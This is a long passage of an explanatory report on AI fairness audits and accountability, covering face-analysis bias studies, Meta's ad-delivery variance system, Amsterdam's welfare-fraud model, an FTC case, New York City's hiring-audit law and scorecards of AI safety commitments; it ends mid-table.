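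AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to help choose which projects to examine. They also could not fully see how suppliers had built the systems that AstraZeneca bought. An employee who was asked about one system's training data had tried and failed to get it from the outside partner. Mökander and Floridi point out that if a company audits only what it builds itself, its staff could avoid scrutiny by sending risky projects to suppliers.

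The study discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, but it still acknowledges what the audit left out. It says that an audit with no technical element can't verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) adds that without agreed standards, calling a system audited may give people a false sense of security.

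### Independence and payment

An auditor who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and may soften their conclusions without being asked. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropists and the developers generally fund the organisations that assess the most capable models. The developers take part voluntarily, negotiate confidential contracts, and can decline to work with the same assessor on the next model.

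The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For 233 of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent experts recheck 20% of their visits. In the second year, these auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

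Under the normal system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. An audit often sold for less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Auditors in the new system reported much more accurately, and the plants they audited then polluted less. In a separate test, roughly doubling government inspections did not significantly reduce pollution.

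The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. AI audits would also be harder to recheck. A second inspector can take another sample from the same chimney, but two competent AI auditors might choose different tests and reach different conclusions. Rechecking would work best for measures such as an impact ratio, which another auditor could recalculate from the same records.

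Under a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, leading AI companies would pay into a common fund for assessments. This would make auditors less dependent on any one client. It would work less well if the companies also chose who received the money, since an auditor who was harsh on one of them might worry about offending the rest. Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers or regulators, but say there is too little evidence to recommend a model. Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but no obvious reason to favour one source of payment over another.

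Evaluators need more than money to be independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that they need the freedom to judge and publish, the means to run and repeat their tests, and the ability to continue over time. The study covers 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. Kenya contributed substantially, but this doesn't show that it could have repeated the evaluation alone. In the African projects, teams that designed an evaluation but didn't control the computers, funding or model access it relied on were at most partly independent.

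In December 2025, a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for the access, resources and freedom an outside evaluation needs. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it discloses its funding in every public report and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. If SecureBio thinks it had too little access to judge a risk, it says so in the report.

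These are commitments too, and readers can check some of them, such as the one to disclose a report's funding, but they can't tell from the report whether SecureBio softened a finding to keep a developer's cooperation. The standard also does not oblige a developer to invite SecureBio back.

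## Where do fairness promises and audit results diverge?

A poor audit result shows that an organisation broke a promise only if it made the promise before the test and the promise covered the system tested. The best-known audit of commercial AI doesn't meet that standard, although its follow-up comes closer.

### Face analysis at Microsoft, IBM and Face++

In April and May 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. At the time, none of the companies' documentation reported accuracy on standard benchmarks. Microsoft warned that its product "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. IBM published its principles on trust and transparency in May 2018, a year after the test, so the results can't count as a breach of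 them.

Two existing sets of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the final rating of each person's skin on a six-point scale, and they split the scale into a lighter and a darker half. The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

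| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but at least 61% of each product's mistakes. A company that published only its product's overall accuracy could have reported about 90% without revealing this disparity.

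Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether differences in photo sharpness explained the result, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good quality and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm at the time, which is a conflict of interest, though the results were unfavorable to Microsoft.

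The companies received the findings in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them, and all three released new versions within seven months. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test for a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing*, and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

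| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Microsoft and IBM had both said that their new versions were more accurate across these groups, and the follow-up supports them. It provides weaker evidence that public naming caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products could have been improving too, and two companies make a small comparison group. The researchers had not released the test set, so the companies named first couldn't have trained on it directly, but its portraits came from public websites, where the companies could have found them.

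IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. In the 2017 test, IBM's software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so a confidence cut-off would probably remove many of the errors the audit was examining. IBM's figure may have been accurate only for customers who discarded all answers below the cut-off.

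Amazon's gap later closed as well. *Saving Face* (2020), which used photographs of celebrities, measured gaps on this task of 0.5 points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai, another supplier. But Amazon and Microsoft still had large gaps on other face-analysis tasks, and *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested.

Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from checking who they are. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition programs, many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, while Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to police. Improving accuracy would not have addressed the objection that police should not use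 the technology at all.

### Advertising at Meta

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Facebook's software then selects which of those people see it. The first outside audits of this second step used paired advertisements with identical targeting and found that the software could skew delivery by race and sex even when the advertiser had chosen neutral settings.

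Facebook, now Meta, changed its tools under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, but a later audit still found bias in them. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements, and the two sides settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using one targeting tool for housing, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System".

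This system checks who has seen an advertisement so far, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the audience closer to the eligible population. The measure it tries to reduce is:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

The shares are percentages of impressions, the times the advertisement appears on someone's screen. If men and women should each receive half the impressions but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

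In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on how many housing advertisements must stay within a variance of 10% and of 5%, which made Meta's promise unusually easy to check. The results below cover May to August 2024, the last period in the reports on the department's case page.

| Housing advertisements with at least 300 impressions | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
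| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met all four targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. These figures come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the government accepted. An earlier Guidehouse report put the two race results at 81.3% and 58.8%, so Meta's margin had grown.

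Guidehouse's percentages matched Meta's exactly, but the consultancy calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and checked whether omissions could have changed the outcome, but it did not place any advertisements itself. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta pays the reviewer, and that the reviewer has little means of verifying the totals.

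Imana's team ran its own test as an ordinary advertiser, buying pairs of identical advertisements and labelling one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. Meta requires that label on real housing advertisements, so the team advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. They built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure sex.

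An outside test supports what Meta reported for housing. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the housing label, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance for sex was already below 5% in most cases.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, saying that these used the same framework. The researchers tested this with the hair product advertisement, which they expected to reach mostly Black women. The table shows what share of its impressions went to Black users.

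| Label on the advertisement | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Imana and colleagues conclude that the system works much less well for jobs and credit than for housing. They estimate that the eligible share was 42%, so the job and credit versions differed from that by 13 to 18 points and the housing version by at most 2.

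The conclusion depends heavily on the 42% estimate of the eligible share. Meta does not publish this share, so the researchers estimated it from the average result of the advertisements with the system switched on, which assumes that the system was working. If the true share were 50%, the housing version would be off by 6 or 7 points and the job and credit versions by 5 to 10, and most of the contrast would disappear. I think 42% is closer to the truth than 50%, because labelling advertisements for very different products as housing made their audiences more similar. But this part of the study used one advertisement and three audiences, and needs repeating with real job advertisements.

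Meta never made a numerical promise on jobs and credit, so it didn't break one even if the finding is right. The court's targets apply only to housing. But an employer who read that Meta had extended the system to jobs would still have expected similar results there.

Meta kept its promise on housing advertisements, but its targets cover each group's share of impressions and not how many people see the advertisements, which also matters to people looking for a home. If each sex should receive half of the impressions, an algorithm could show an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance for sex would be zero. In the paired tests, switching on Meta's system cut the number of people reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by about 12%. In four of the six tests with the hair advertisement, both of the groups compared lost viewers.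 Imana and colleagues tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups instead, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

Amsterdam made its promise to residents through a manifesto called "Tada: clear about data". A coalition of parties that had just taken over the city government adopted it as the basis of its digital policy. Waag's *Tada data manifest* describes the manifesto's six values as the work of local citizens and organisations. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Implementatie TADA* (2020), the city presents the manifesto as a guide to protecting civil rights and giving people fair access to digital technology. The city was training staff in these values by 2019.

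That year the city also began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that might contain errors and send them to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

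The manifesto did not define fairness, so the city had to choose a measure. It decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model that let readers compare this measure with the alternatives.

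| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing to investigate among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. In the last row, however, flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken than flags on non-Dutch applicants.

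The city found this bias itself by running the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and having experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost vanished on the old applications.

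With these results, the city put Smart Check on the public Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, quoted here in an automatic translation from Dutch, states that the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023, and neither claim proved true. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding real problems. This may be partly because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

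The 22% figure is uncertain. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 95% interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from about 0.9 to 1.6, so chance could explain the difference. At twice those rates, chance would be a less likely explanation. Either way, a pilot of this size could not have shown that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

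In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), some team members had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, and a contract with the consultancy Deloitte added €35,000.

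The Pulitzer Center article also describes objections that no bias test could have answered. A council of welfare recipients and advocates told the city in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, argued that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women. In its own analysis, Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked. The city ran these calculations for the journalists because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so their audit relied partly on the city's honesty.

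I would not call this a broken promise, because Amsterdam said it would test whether the new method was better for residents, did so, and acted on the result. The claim on the Algorithm Register is harder to defend. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, is marked "out of use" but still includes the claim about equal treatment and doesn't mention what the pilot found. Someone who treated the register as evidence of practice would record a success.

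Stopping the model did not make the welfare process fair. Applications went back to caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, their mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, as the model's did in the pilot. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision, a Californian company that sells face-recognition software, made far bolder claims than Amsterdam. It advertised its software as free of gender and racial bias and among the most accurate on the market. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, alleged that the company had no adequate support for either claim. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and computer-generated variants of those images, not on millions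 of faces as it had said.

The IntelliVision case is the plainest mismatch of the four because the claim came first and covered the product in question. It isn't an outcome audit like *Gender Shades*, though. The FTC did not have to measure how much worse the software worked for one group than another, because a company needs evidence for any fact it advertises. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that NIST's test results undermined the claims.

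IntelliVision agreed to an FTC order that became final in January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). The order bars the company from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how well it works for different groups. The company can claim its software is free of bias only if it has "competent and reliable testing", a phrase that Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) quotes from the proposed order. The order does not require the software to improve, so IntelliVision could comply by deleting a claim from its website.

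A claim of "zero bias" is also nearly impossible to support, since a test that finds no gap can't rule out a small one. Even Microsoft's improved product, the best in the 2018 follow-up, had a gap of 1.5 points on a simpler task.

### Which promises failed

Meta's promise on housing, which included a number, a baseline, a deadline and a reviewer, held up best. IntelliVision's, which was stated without limits, held up worst. This probably isn't a coincidence, but it doesn't mean that precise promises make systems fairer. Meta and the government negotiated targets that Meta could meet, and a lawsuit gave Meta a reason to meet them.

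Most of the other failures occurred just outside the tested conditions. Amazon's and Microsoft's systems had small gaps in guessing a person's sex but large ones on other tasks. Meta's system worked for housing but apparently much less well for jobs and credit, and Amsterdam's model looked fair on old applications but not on new ones. IBM's low error rate excluded doubtful answers. In each case, a reader could easily have mistaken a claim about one set of conditions for a claim about the whole product.

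These cases can't show how often fairness promises fail, because they aren't a random sample. Meta is included because the government sued it, IntelliVision because a regulator acted, and Amsterdam because it gave journalists its code and data when they asked. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Before outsiders investigated, neither had an unfavorable test result to publish, so a count of failed audits would have made Amsterdam look worse than both.

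The cases also leave out many of the systems people now worry about most. None of them includes a language model that ranks job applicants, a program that sets loan terms, or a tool that decides which patients a doctor sees first. The Meta experiment comes closest, but it measured who saw ads for jobs or credit, not who was hired or given credit. To estimate how often promises fail, researchers would have to draw a random sample from a list of promises, such as those made by De Laat's 19 companies, audit the systems those promises cover, and count every result.

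## What did New York's mandatory hiring audits show?

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. A law that made every employer publish an audit would provide evidence on far more than a few hand-picked cases. Organisations have published more than a hundred audits under Local Law 144, but nobody knows how many the law required.

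### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies filling jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to that office. They may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) defines such a tool as software that uses machine learning or similar methods, helps an employer make employment decisions, and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Screening applicants counts as an employment decision, but searching a CV database for people to approach does not, because they haven't applied for the job.

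DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit "substantially assists or replaces" to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment.

Suppose two employers use the same software to help choose whom to interview. The first gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and education and experience 30% each. The second gives the score and education 30% each, and experience 40%. An applicant would see no difference between them, but only the first needs an audit, unless the second also lets the score overrule conclusions it drew from the other criteria.

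Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. According to Wright and colleagues, the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by the racial and ethnic categories that employers report to the federal government, and by each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

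Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 complies as fully as one whose audit shows 1.0, provided that both publish their results. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to both. An employer that uses a tool without an audit breaks Local Law 144 even if the tool is perfectly unbiased.

### What 155 students found

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues tested whether a job applicant could find these documents. They trained 155 Cornell University students for an hour, then had them spend up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

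The students found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These counts come from the first preprint of the study. Some of the 18 reports were duplicates, so the figure of 13 audit reports in some accounts is the number of distinct documents. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

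The 5% figure is probably a little high because the researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list that included employers from a pilot study, which had already found audits from 14 employers. Most of the list consisted of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. It also leans towards professional jobs, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

Students often found nothing in the time allowed, even after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Some apparent notices were statements that the employer did not use such tools. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

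### Null compliance

The missing audits do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues use the term **null compliance** for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law or was never required. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and the right-hand column below shows how the law applies to each.

| Explanation | Does the employer break the law? |
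|---|---|
| It does not use an automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law does not cover it | No, if it is right |
| It had an audit done and sends notices by email or post | Not by doing so, but it must still publish the audit summary |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be in a clear and conspicuous place |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
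| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done but kept the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |

The students found 14 audit reports among the 267 employers with jobs in the city, but the compliance rate depends on how many of those employers used covered tools. The rate would be 100% if only those 14 did, and 7% if 200 did.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, so the law had changed that company's behavior without producing an audit or a notice.

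Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But employers with poor results may be less likely to publish them, since a low ratio could help someone sue. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Before the students began searching, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city. This evidence makes selective publication likely, but it doesn't show how many audits went unpublished.

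### The 116 published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public list, so they searched employers' careers pages and auditors' websites over 18 months. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. They still had to drop one report that disappeared before they had saved it properly.

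The researchers ended up with 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which filed the complaint about HireVue's software. The team published its data and code, so others can check the results.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with the nine out of 386, because it counts audits, not individual ratios. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low one puts it among the 53%. If an audit has 15 ratios and each has a 5% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. At a rate of nine in 386, the chance would be about 30%. These estimates are rough because ratios in the same audit are not independent, but they suggest that low ratios were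 also somewhat more common in the larger collection.

Gerchick and colleagues then divided each audit's results into separate sets by sex, by race, and by the two combined. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 23% of the sets, and none of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the selection rate for a non-white group was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The other 59% had no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios could be due to chance, especially for small groups.

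These ratios are only as reliable as the data used to calculate them. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the rest. The city allows test data when there are too few real records for a meaningful audit, but sets no standards for it. One auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores will give every large group nearly the same result, so such an audit would make almost any tool look fair. In another audit with test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

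Real records have a different problem, because auditors can pool them from several employers, as DCI did in the audit that Pfizer posted. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in different employers' reports, which they call "silent duplicates". The HireVue audits posted by Pfizer, JetBlue, Citizens and Burlington probably share some analyses. JetBlue's audit may therefore tell an applicant very little about how JetBlue uses the software.

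For scoring tools, the required comparison with the median can also miss the effect of an employer's pass mark. If an employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, the share of each group scoring in the top half doesn't show who gets an interview.

The auditors didn't all calculate the impact ratio in the same way. The city's definition compares each group with the most-selected group, so the ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools, in which DCI sometimes compared groups with one that wasn't the most selected because of how it combined data.

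### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. The auditor reports how many such applicants there were but leaves them out of the impact ratios, which can make a large difference. For example, if an employer's tool assesses 1,400 people and 400 of them did not state their sex, the impact ratios for sex cover only the other 1,000.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
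|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded | 250 of 500 (50%) | 225 of 500 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Sex not recorded | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 370 of 700 (53%) | 265 of 700 (38%) | 0.72 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.90 and state that the sex of 400 applicants was unknown. Readers of the audit could not work out that the true ratio was 0.72, below the four-fifths threshold. The example is deliberately extreme, and missing data could also make a tool look worse than it is.

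Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could move the published ratios. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and the audit has *x* applicants of unknown identity. The group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belonged to it and the tool selected them:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

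In the example, the women's selection rate ranges from 225/900 to 625/900, or 25% to 69%. Dividing by the men's published rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.5 and 1.39. The method holds the men's rate fixed, so the true ratio could be slightly below 0.5. If the unknown applicants were 300 women whom the tool rejected and 100 men whom it selected, the ratio would be 0.48.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. This doesn't mean that 70% of the ratios were wrong or that 70% of the tools discriminate. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. They thought this assumption was unlikely to hold, but assigning every unknown applicant to one group is hardly more realistic. The gap between the two figures shows that the audits establish little when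 a lot of data is missing.

The researchers recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for applicants of unknown identity. This is worth doing, but it would barely help in the example, where knowing that the tool selected 160 of the 400 would raise the lowest possible ratio only from 0.48 to 0.49.

Estimating applicants' race or sex from other information would leave fewer people out of these audits, but the city forbids it. The reviews of Meta's housing advertisements did use estimated race. Estimates introduce their own errors, though an auditor could report them separately.

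Companies have drawn confident conclusions despite missing data. BABL AI's audits of Eightfold's software included findings that the tool had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

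### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the agency received very few and did not check whether the complaints system was working. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP. Fixing the helpline would solve only part of the problem, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that software scored them. An employer that ignores the law completely is therefore unlikely to attract complaints.

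DCWP had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same material and found at least 17 possible cases. Several of these could involve the same company, and some may not be violations, so the number of companies that broke the law is unknown. Still, the difference suggests that DCWP's review was superficial. Its staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

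Null compliance is less of an obstacle to reviewing posted audits, because an employer that posts an audit to comply with the law has usually accepted that the law applies. Anyone can then check the audit for missing information. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. Some of those audits came from software vendors, which don't have to publish the date. But according to DLA Piper, the city's review covered companies that had posted audits, so it would have missed any company that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

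DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and write down its procedures. It also said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations could make the most difference, because investigators can't decide whether the law applies without knowing how much weight an employer gives a score.

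Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but *Auditing the Audits* (June 2025) reported no known enforcement action under the law. The city has since toughened its enforcement in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

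WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Law firms and auditors sell compliance help, so they have an interest in stressing the risk.

In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the New York City Council also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The researchers could estimate how many audits should exist by asking employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

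## What do scorecards of AI safety commitments measure?

AI safety has a problem similar to the missing audits in New York. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models and protect them from theft, but nobody required them to publish proof. Several groups of researchers have since looked for proof and scored each company. Most of the scores are percentages or grades, so they look alike, but they measure different things.

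Suppose a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A researcher could judge how precise the promise is, check whether the company has published test results, or ask the model for help with a weapon and record its answers. The company could do well on any one of these measures and badly on the other two.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the promises that 12 companies made in their safety frameworks. Most other scorecards measure disclosure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for public evidence that 16 companies kept their promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates 13 developers on what they publish, whether or not they promised to publish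 it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests the models themselves, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines promises, disclosure and tests.

### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments cover subjects such as testing, security and research on risks to society, but they don't specify what a company must do to meet them. Wang and colleagues therefore split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They searched for what each company had published by 31 December 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator with enough evidence. They ignored leaks, press reports and other people's analyses,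 so each company could influence its score by deciding what to publish.

Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four (13%).

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. The table shows how Anthropic scored on each of the commitment's three parts.

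| Wording of the commitment | Anthropic's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | 1 | It described security measures for the weights, including controls that require two people |
| "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | 1 | Its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme |
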